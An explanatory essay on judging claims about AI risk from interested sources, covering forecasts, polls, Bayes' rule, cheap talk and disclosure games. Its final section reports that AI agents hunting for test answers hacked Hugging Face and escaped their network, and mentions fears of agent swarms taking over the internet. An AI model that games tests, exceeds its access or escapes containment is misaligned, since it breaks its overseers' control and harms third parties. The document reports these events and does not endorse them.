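# How to weigh what different groups say about AI risk when every source has an angle

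## Who speaks about AI risk and how far apart they are

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems, or people using them, will do serious harm, ranging from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. In 2025 and 2026, company executives, their employees, university researchers, campaigners, forecasters, politicians and survey respondents gave views on it that ranged from no risk at all to near-certain disaster. Few listeners can check the technical claims themselves, so they have to learn from people who know more, and whose money, reputation or job often depends on being believed.

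### The groups

Company leaders disagree about AI risk. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0%, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, September 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%. The Amodei and Musk figures come from a Bloomberg article, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, September 2026).

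Some of these leaders' employees sound more alarmed. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Tom's Hardware quotes Hubinger in *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*.

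Leading academics disagree too. According to an opinion column in the Financial Express, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize, told the BBC on 9 September 2026 that an estimate above 10% was not unreasonable. Yann LeCun, whom the press also calls a "godfather" of AI, has "zero concerns" about extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun now runs his own AI company, AMI Labs, so he belongs to both the academic and industry groups.

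Safety organisations are at the most alarmed end of the range. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called their 2025 book about superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a claim of near certainty about what happens if such AI is built. Researchers who study the harms AI already does tend to find such talk unhelpful. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute dismissed "Terminator" scenarios in September 2026 as a distraction from real issues, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Among commentators, the writer and AI critic Gary Marcus took a similar view that month. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and pointed to harms already under way.

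Governments have no single view either. In September 2026, President Trump called the fears a hoax, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligent AI.

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly about world events. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In mid-2026, the typical superforecaster on a different panel gave a 70% chance of a harmful AI event by 2050. The two forecasts are compatible because the second was about a far smaller event, defined as 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

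### Different questions, different numbers

The 70% comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the panel's ninth survey, reports that the median expert (the middle one when answers are ranked) gave 62% to that same harmful event by 2050. The survey also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert gave that 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow, meaning AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid, meaning AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. Depending on the question, the same group of experts in the same month gave risks from 0.08% to 62%, a difference of almost 800 times.

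People arguing in public about AI risk seldom define their terms this carefully. Huang's 0% covered the period to 2030 and Hubinger's 10% the period to about 2036, so someone who thought all the danger lay after 2030 could accept both. Huang would not, since he has called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense". Amodei's "really, really badly" includes outcomes other than extinction. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive.

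Other people use "AI risk" to mean harms that economists or the police could count. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts what rapid AI progress would do to work in the United States. The experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop, or some ten million jobs. LEAP's median expert expected losses from fraud and other cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress, or $70 billion under rapid progress.

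Estimates also depend on what safeguards people expect. Some LEAP members gave low probabilities of catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to force protective rules first. Hubinger wrote alongside his 10% estimate that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe. Someone who puts the risk at 30% if nothing changes may agree about the technology with someone who puts it at 3% because they expect changes, and disagree only about politics.

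Even after allowing for all this, a real gap remains. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of disaster.) Lohn suspects that loose terms explain part of even this gap, and adds a problem that better definitions wouldn't fix. Suppose you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, and could be as high as 4/6 if all the unseen faces have stars. Going by the faces you have seen, you might estimate 1/3. When someone gives a single figure for AI catastrophe, readers can't tell which of these the speaker means. They also can't tell whether a person who says 25% has weighed strong evidence on both sides or knows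 almost nothing.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP puts the same written questions to several of these groups at once. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys, or waves: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also answered. Experts receive $2,000 a year plus prizes for accuracy, and each question has a rule for settling it later. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90.

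Most surveys of AI researchers, such as those by the group AI Impacts, record opinions at a single point in time. The LEAP panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as a way to tell real changes of mind from noise. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also pays for much work on AI safety, helped fund the panel.

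The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before the summer's security incidents and the September warnings. It repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Answers used a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The main results below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

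| Wave 8 question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean expected impact by 2040, among people who answered both times (2025 answer in brackets) | 8.06 (7.86) | 7.89 (7.50) | 7.25 (7.18) |
| Median year by which AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
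| Expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The public on this panel expects the least from AI and also likes it the least, so people's fear of AI doesn't come from imagining it as more powerful than specialists do. Experts and superforecasters expect both more good and more harm from AI than the public does. In wave 9, the public gave the 50-death event a 35% chance, about half of what the superforecasters gave.

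All three groups may be underestimating AI progress. Their median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The table mixes means and medians, and the difference matters more for AI risk than for most subjects. Suppose five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%. The median is 2%. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 13.8%, mostly because of the 60% estimate. A journalist could honestly report either number as the group's view.

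LEAP's organisers once reported a forecast vote share as a probability. In the first wave, they asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that progress had been "rapid". The average expert answered 23%, and the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a vote share is not a probability, just as a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote does not have a 55% chance of winning. The Institute corrected the text, according to the comments under *Introducing LEAP*. The wave 8 question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that beats most professionals at nearly all desk work for a comparable cost, also asks about the panel's future opinion. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens.

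The group an expert belongs to may explain less about their views than the headlines suggest. When the Institute compared its four kinds of expert two at a time, question by question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance alone would produce. Karger and colleagues likewise found that people within a group disagreed about AI's economic effects far more than the groups differed from one another. Neither result concerns extinction, on which the groups could still differ, but both are a reason not to assume that Huang speaks for industry or Hinton for universities.

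### What polls of the public measure

Pollsters mostly ask the public about extinction in words rather than numbers, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely. POLITICO's poll of 2,064 adults, from 13 to 15 September 2026, asked about the risk that advanced AI will "someday" do so, and 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. SmarterArticles reports both polls. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".

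The polls behind the 53%, 63% and 73% figures measured different things, so together they don't establish a rising trend. Someone who thinks extinction has a 2% chance can reasonably be very concerned about it, and "someday" has no end date. The two later polls also came within weeks of the September warnings, when the subject filled the news. The 17% is the most striking figure because "almost certain" leaves little room for interpretation, though it is hard to know how many of those people would give the same answer after spending 44 minutes on a questionnaire. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

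### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A *credence* is how likely a person thinks a claim is, given as a probability. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a credence, but a phrase like "very concerned" is not. Odds express the same information as the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% gives odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4.

Odds make it easy to state how evidence should change a credence. The rule goes back to the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes:

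new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose you are considering a used car and give it a 20% chance of a gearbox fault. On the test drive a warning light comes on, which happens in 60% of cars with the fault and 10% of cars without it, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying your initial odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives 6 to 4, or a 60% chance of a fault. If the light came on equally often in both kinds of car, the ratio would be 1 and your estimate would not change.

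Starting points also matter. A friend who started at 1% and accepts all of those figures ends up at just under 6%. Some people may disagree widely about AI risk because they started from different estimates, even though they interpret the latest incident the same way.

### Three kinds of angle

When the evidence is a person's statement, the likelihood ratio depends on what else could have led them to make it. An *angle* is anything about a source, other than the truth of its claim, that helps explain why it makes that claim. Angles come in three kinds.

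*Interest* is what a speaker gains or loses if others believe the claim, such as money, status, attention or a job. Huang's company, Nvidia, supplies much of the hardware that AI companies run on, so it would lose sales if AI slowed down, and the Financial Express column suggests that this may influence his view. Huang makes the same kind of charge against people who predict the end of the world, telling CBS that they must have "ulterior reasons", perhaps political ones or a wish for attention.

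A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because the people we hear from differ systematically from the people we don't. LEAP measured one among its experts. Many members of Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, treat AI catastrophe as a priority. By a deliberately broad definition, 14% of the experts whom LEAP first set out to recruit had ties to the movement, compared with 28% of those who responded. Staff of the top AI labs were under-represented, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave the over-represented people less weight, the overall results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers recorded.

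A person's *viewpoint* is the training, values and assumptions they use to interpret evidence. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI news, and hardly anyone in either has an income that depends on whether AI is dangerous. They differed in the values and assumptions they brought to the news, including whom they trusted to interpret it.

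## What a statement from an interested party is worth

Almost everyone who speaks about AI risk gains or loses something if others believe them, so asking whether a speaker is biased seldom helps a listener choose between them. A more useful question is how much more likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to a person's statement instead of the car's warning light. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) apply it to testimony this way in *Argument Content and Argument Source*.

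### How far a warning should move a listener

Nobody has yet seen whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so no speaker can report it. But a speaker's words can be evidence for or against a more modest claim, that a well-informed, disinterested observer would rate the risk high. Suppose you give that claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers that follow are also illustrative.

The first speaker runs an organisation that gets more money and attention when people worry about AI. You judge that this person would warn the public 90% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, so the warning raises your probability that the claim is true from 10% to about 11%.

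The second speaker has to give up a well-paid job to speak. Most people in that position keep quiet even when they are worried, so you expect a warning 30% of the time if the claim is true and 3% if it is false. The warning is 10 times as likely if the claim is true, so your odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, a credence of about 53%.

A *statement against interest* is one that the speaker stands to lose something by making. The potential loss matters because it deters people with weak reasons more than people with strong ones. If it deterred both equally, it would add nothing to the statement's weight as evidence. For example, cutting the first speaker's 90% and 80% by two thirds each leaves the ratio at 1.125.

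An honest source also needs to be well informed. Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues, in *Can a Bayes' Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, treat a witness's trustworthiness and access to accurate information separately. An impartial person who knows nothing about AI is as likely to warn of danger when there is none as when there is, so their warning isn't evidence of danger. An engineer with shares in an AI company may be more worth listening to.

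| Speaker | Warns if claim is true | Warns if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Your credence after a warning | Your credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from warning | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% | 5% |
| Pays to warn | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% | 7% |
| Impartial but uninformed | 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

As the last column shows, your credence should halve if the first speaker, who nearly always warns, says nothing. You learn more from that person's silence than from the warning, but only if you notice the silence, and newspapers rarely report that someone has not spoken.

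### Speakers who might have said it anyway

Usually you can't tell which kind of speaker you are listening to. Let *q* be the chance that this person would give the warning whatever the evidence. Otherwise the person responds to the evidence, warning with probability *a* if the claim is true and *b* if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then

[q + (1 − q)a] / [q + (1 − q)b]

Take *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.06, and suppose your estimate of the risk starts at 10%. If you are sure the speaker responds to evidence, *q* is 0, the ratio is 10, and the warning raises your estimate to 53%. If *q* is 0.5, the ratio is 0.8/0.53, or about 1.5, and the warning raises your estimate only to 14%. Even a 10% suspicion that the speaker doesn't respond to evidence lowers the ratio to about 4.

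Small suspicions weaken the evidence this much because its strength came from how rarely the speaker would raise a false alarm. The ratio also can't exceed 1/*q*, because the top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least *q*. If you think there is an even chance that a warning is pure marketing, it can at most double your odds, which would raise a probability of 10% to 18%, however much the speaker knows.

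The warning should also change what you think of the speaker. In the example with *q* at 0.5, you began with a 50% chance that this person would warn regardless. After the warning, that chance is 90%, because such people always warn and the others seldom do, but your credence in the claim still goes up. McGrew (2025) makes the general point in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that testimony can lower a witness's credibility and still substantially confirm what the witness said. People seem to reason roughly like this without being taught. In the experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants changed their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was.

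### Discounting a statement without believing its opposite

The ratio stays above 1 as long as *a* is larger than *b*, and at *q* = 0.9 it is still 1.06. So a biased statement is weak evidence for what it asserts, and almost never evidence against it. Hahn and colleagues note that a statement makes its opposite likelier only when the speaker is a liar, meaning someone more likely to say it when it is false than when it is true. Nvidia's chip sales are therefore a reason to give little weight to Huang's 0%, but not to think the risk is higher than you thought before he spoke.

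Political scientists have found that some voters who already like a candidate come to like them more after hearing something bad about them. Some researchers attribute this to irrational loyalty, but *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes scenarios in which rational voters would react the same way.

A weak case can also be evidence against its own conclusion. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* recommends asking whether the evidence in an article is stronger or weaker than you would have expected. If a well-funded lobby group with good researchers produces three weak arguments, it probably had no better ones. This inference works only when the speaker knew the subject and chose the best material available, so a weak case from someone new to the topic is mostly evidence about that person.

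### Selective reporting

Most interested parties don't need to lie, because they can choose which true things to mention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has a strong position on AI risk himself, gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and you think both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads.

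The LessWrong post *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails by two to one. A reporter sees ten flips and tells you that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. What you should conclude depends on how the reporter chose which flips to mention. If the reporter had decided in advance to tell you about those three, each head doubles the odds, giving 8 to 1, or an 89% chance that the coin favours heads. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, or 6%. If the reporter always picks out three heads when there are at least three, the report raises the probability only from 50% to about 59%, because either coin will usually produce that many.

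The same three facts can therefore support 89%, 59% or 6%, depending on how the reporter chose them. A listener who knows the selection rule can correct for it, but one who mistakes a partisan for an impartial reporter can end up badly wrong even if every statement is true. Having more facts to choose from makes this worse. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, enough for a partisan to argue that it favours tails. AI systems now do so much work that impressive successes and alarming failures are both easy to collect.

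*Expert Disagreement* (2017), written by a consultant after four decades of advising organisations on risk controversies, reports that experts also choose which facts to showcase, and do so even more often than they dispute one another's facts. He used to ask his clients' experts, in confidence, for their opponents' best arguments, and surprisingly often they thought the question unfair. His evidence is personal experience, but the question is a good one to ask anyone who speaks about AI risk.

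### When silence gives the game away

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most economic models of interested speakers assume either that they can withhold information but cannot lie, or that they can say anything at no cost.

When companies can withhold information but cannot lie, their silence can reveal what they are withholding. Suppose several companies put their AI models through the same safety test, graded from 1 to 5 with 5 the best, and each may publish its grade or keep quiet. A company with a 5 publishes. Readers then know that the silent companies scored 4 or less, so a company with a 4 publishes to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning leads companies with a 3, and then those with a 2, to publish. Only companies with a 1 stay silent, and readers can infer their grade. Economists call this "unraveling".

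Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, lists several reasons speakers may not disclose all their evidence. Publishing may be costly, speakers may want to push the audience in different directions, or the audience may not know whether the speaker has any evidence. He models the last case and proves that the more evidence an audience expects a speaker to have, the less favourably it responds to any given disclosure. He cites research on American trials in which jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence.

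Suppose half of all AI models would fail a certain test, and companies publish passes but never failures. If you think there is only a 10% chance that a company ran the test, its silence raises your estimate of the chance that its model would fail from 50% to 53%. If you are 95% sure the company ran it, silence raises that estimate from 50% to 95%. Silence from an AI company that tests its models every week therefore deserves more suspicion than silence from a professor who has no access to them.

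### Talk that costs nothing

Most public statements about AI risk resemble what economists call *cheap talk*. A chief executive, for example, can state any probability of disaster without penalty, and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased speaker can still convey some information this way, but only vaguely.

Suppose an adviser knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely beforehand. You want to take exactly the matching level of precaution, but you know the adviser wants you to take 0.1 more. If you believed precise reports, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. If you responded by subtracting 0.1, the adviser would add 0.2. You therefore can't rely on precise reports, but you can still believe the adviser about whether the danger is below or above 0.3.

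To see why, take a danger of exactly 0.3, for which the adviser wants a precaution of 0.4. You would answer each message with the middle of its range, which is 0.15 for the low message and 0.65 for the high one. Both are 0.25 away from what the adviser wants, so the adviser has no preference between the messages. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers to send the low message, and above it the high one.

In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule for this example, which is that each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 can credibly use three ranges, while one with a bias of 0.25 or more can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel write that communication is more informative "when agents' preferences are more similar".

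The ranges are narrowest at the end of the scale that the adviser would rather not report. An adviser who leans towards alarm can tell you fairly precisely that a danger is small, but their "it is serious" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. So when someone who usually warns offers reassurance, or the reverse, that message is more informative than their usual one, even if they lose nothing by saying it.

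The model makes strong assumptions: the adviser knows the truth, you know the size of the bias, and both of you reason strategically. It also describes only how much information could get through. If the audience ignores everything it hears, speakers have no reason to make their words informative, and that outcome is also stable.

An adviser who wants as much alarm as possible, whatever the truth, can convey nothing about how serious a single danger is, but may still help us judge which of two dangers is worse. Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and wants the customer to buy one of them but doesn't care which. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the customer can believe the recommendation, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a campaigner who wants maximum alarm about AI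 might be a fair guide to whether cyberattacks or engineered diseases are the greater threat. Wolitzky questions how robust the result is, since a speaker with even a slight preference between the two options would probably follow it.

### Competing interested parties

A listener who can't trust either side might still hope to learn the truth by hearing them argue. Courts rely on this, since either the prosecution or the defence has a reason to present each piece of evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined when this works, assuming that the parties supply facts the decision-maker can verify.

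Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what each party wants, because such a person can draw the right conclusion from what one party leaves out. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition is generally not enough. It can make up for these weaknesses when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the underlying condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known.

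In the AI debate, competing interests only partly ensure that the truth comes out. Safety campaigners would happily publish an alarming test result, and chipmakers a reassuring one, but neither can publish results that only an AI company has seen. Some rivals also share an interest. Huang and Amodei disagree about catastrophe, but both sell products that are worth more if customers think AI is powerful, so their dispute is a poor check on claims about how powerful it is. And if the truth is somewhere in the middle, such as a moderate risk that ordinary regulation could handle, perhaps no one has a strong reason to promote it.

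### Why a biased adviser can be the best one to ask

Calvert (1985) argued in *The value of biased information* that a rational decision-maker will sometimes prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one, even if the biased advice is no cheaper. Myers (1998) applied this idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explaining that biased advisers can be useful because their unexpected recommendations can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

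Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous and will block it only if that rises above 50%. A neutral adviser gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the system is dangerous or safe. This adviser is therefore four times as likely to say "dangerous" about a dangerous system as about a safe one, and hearing it raises the minister's estimate to 31%. Hearing "safe" lowers it to 3%. The minister approves the system either way, so the advice makes no difference to the decision. Now suppose the adviser is an AI enthusiast who would call a dangerous system dangerous 30% of the time and a safe one dangerous 3% of the time. A warning from this adviser raises the minister's estimate to 53%, so the minister blocks the system.

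The benefit in this example is small, because the enthusiast misses 70% of the real dangers. It also depends on what the minister already believes. A minister who starts out thinking the odds of danger are 50% will be right 80% of the time by following the neutral adviser, but only about 64% of the time by following the enthusiast. Biased advice is most valuable to someone who already leans the same way as the adviser and would need strong evidence to change course. The adviser must also know something about the system, and the minister must know which way the adviser leans. A reader who thinks AI is probably safe therefore has reason to watch for worries among technology enthusiasts, and one who expects disaster has reason to watch for reassurance from safety researchers.

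### Arguments that a listener can check

A speaker's motives matter much less when they offer an argument you can check yourself than when you have to take their word. Rejecting an argument because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. If Huang is right that people who predict the end of the world have "ulterior reasons", that is a reason to discount their word, but it doesn't weaken their arguments. Likewise, his interest in Nvidia's sales doesn't weaken his own arguments.

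A speaker's motives matter even when you can check the argument, because the speaker may have left something out. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart lists one furnace with a lower lifetime cost than another. If you redo the sums and they are right, his commission doesn't make them wrong, but it is a good reason to ask which furnaces the chart leaves out.

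Yudkowsky warns against taking this suspicion too far and dismissing every unwelcome argument just because someone selected it. If you already know your own side's best arguments, hearing one from the other side is no reason to assume that more evidence in your favour is still to come. Someone new to the subject who has heard only one side has more reason for caution.

Arguments about AI risk usually combine steps that outsiders can check with steps that they can't. Test records can show whether a model copied itself to another computer, and other researchers can repeat the test if they have access to the model. Predicting whether its successors will do so outside a laboratory requires judgement. A speaker's interests should affect how much weight you give that prediction, but should have little effect on how you interpret the test records.

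### Guessed motives and sincere bias

The main weakness of this method is that listeners have to guess the numbers. We are tempted to assign a high *q* to people we disagree with and a low one to people we like, and then nothing anyone says can change our minds. Speakers can also exploit the guesses. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* models a listener who consults several experts but can't see which are biased, and finds that the biased experts have an incentive to imitate the unbiased ones. An apparent sacrifice may also bring the speaker fame or a better job.

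Uncertainty about a speaker's motive weakens a warning as evidence more than people expect. Suppose that, before hearing the warning, you think the speaker is equally likely to gain from giving it, as in the first row of the table, or to lose by it, as in the second. The correct answer is then 14%, not the 32% you would get by averaging the two rows' answers, 11% and 53%. People who gain from warning do it far more often, so hearing a warning makes it more likely that the speaker is one of them.

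Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that interests can also distort an expert's opinions without any lying, making them "less likely to be accurate even if sincere". One of his examples is an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire. Spending years studying AI risk among colleagues who all fear it, or building AI among colleagues who don't, might have a similar effect even with no money involved.

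This limits what a statement against interest can show. Giving up a salary to speak is good evidence that a person believes the warning. But it is evidence that the warning is right only if that person would probably have believed something else had the evidence been different. Suppose the speaker who gives up a salary belongs to a circle in which nearly everyone becomes convinced of the danger, and would warn 30% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false. The speaker gives up as much as before, but the ratio of those two probabilities is 1.5 instead of 10, so the warning raises your estimate that the claim is true to 14% instead of 53%.

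## Company leaders and staff: are the warnings marketing?

Some of the people who warn that AI could kill everyone also build and sell it. The *marketing explanation* is the view that AI companies warn of catastrophe because the warnings benefit them. If it is right, the companies would give these warnings whatever the evidence, so a listener should learn almost nothing from them. This argument became prominent in September 2026, after several company employees gave warnings under their own names.

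### July to October 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the agents were looking for answers to a test and escaped from their network through previously unknown software flaws. That month, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, roughly 1,400 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a way to slow AI development.

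METR investigated the hack at OpenAI's request and published a report in late August. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), backed him with the estimate of more than 10%.

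Within days, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, joined the call (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). At the end of the month, the safety non-profit Palisade Research released frominside.ai, a collection of video testimonies from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

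OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with its investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI says that they broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns.

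The three deny sharing anything confidential, and Greenblatt denies leaking to the press. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, though she had asked the company to remove that access. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Balesni believes the company fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI" (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not published details of what it thinks they did, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

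### How alarm could pay

Critics have proposed several ways a company might profit from frightening people. The simplest is that warning about a product's dangers also advertises its power. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue agents and civilisational disaster win press coverage and impress investors. The timing fits this explanation, since Coxon and Hubinger posted weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $2 trillion, twice its valuation in its last private funding round.

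Talk of extinction may also create a smokescreen for present harms, whether or not anyone intends it, according to Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London. Ball (2026) reports his point in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* and adds that doom stories misdirect responsibility. For example, news reports described the agents that hacked Hugging Face as having "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. A company accused of carelessness might well prefer that people blame an uncontrollable machine.

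A third possible benefit is regulation that shuts out rivals. If AI is dangerous enough, governments might allow only a few well-connected companies to build it. Critics can point to Amodei's own plan. He wants governments to make other leading companies accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do, and to limit the rate of unchecked progress. Such limits could favor whichever company is already ahead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". China has its own interest here, since Amodei also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips.

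Warnings about AI risk may also help companies hire. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, says in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* that AI labs find doom arguments tempting because they help "recruit certain types of folks". He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he sees some of the industry from inside, but he may also feel some loyalty to OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

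The marketing explanation doesn't require anyone to lie. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger meant what they wrote. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that technology companies promoted the myth of their own genius so well that they now seem to believe it. On this view, companies run by people who sincerely fear their own product get more attention, money and recruits, and so become the companies we hear from. This is the most plausible form of the marketing explanation, and evidence that the people giving the warnings are sincere doesn't count against it.

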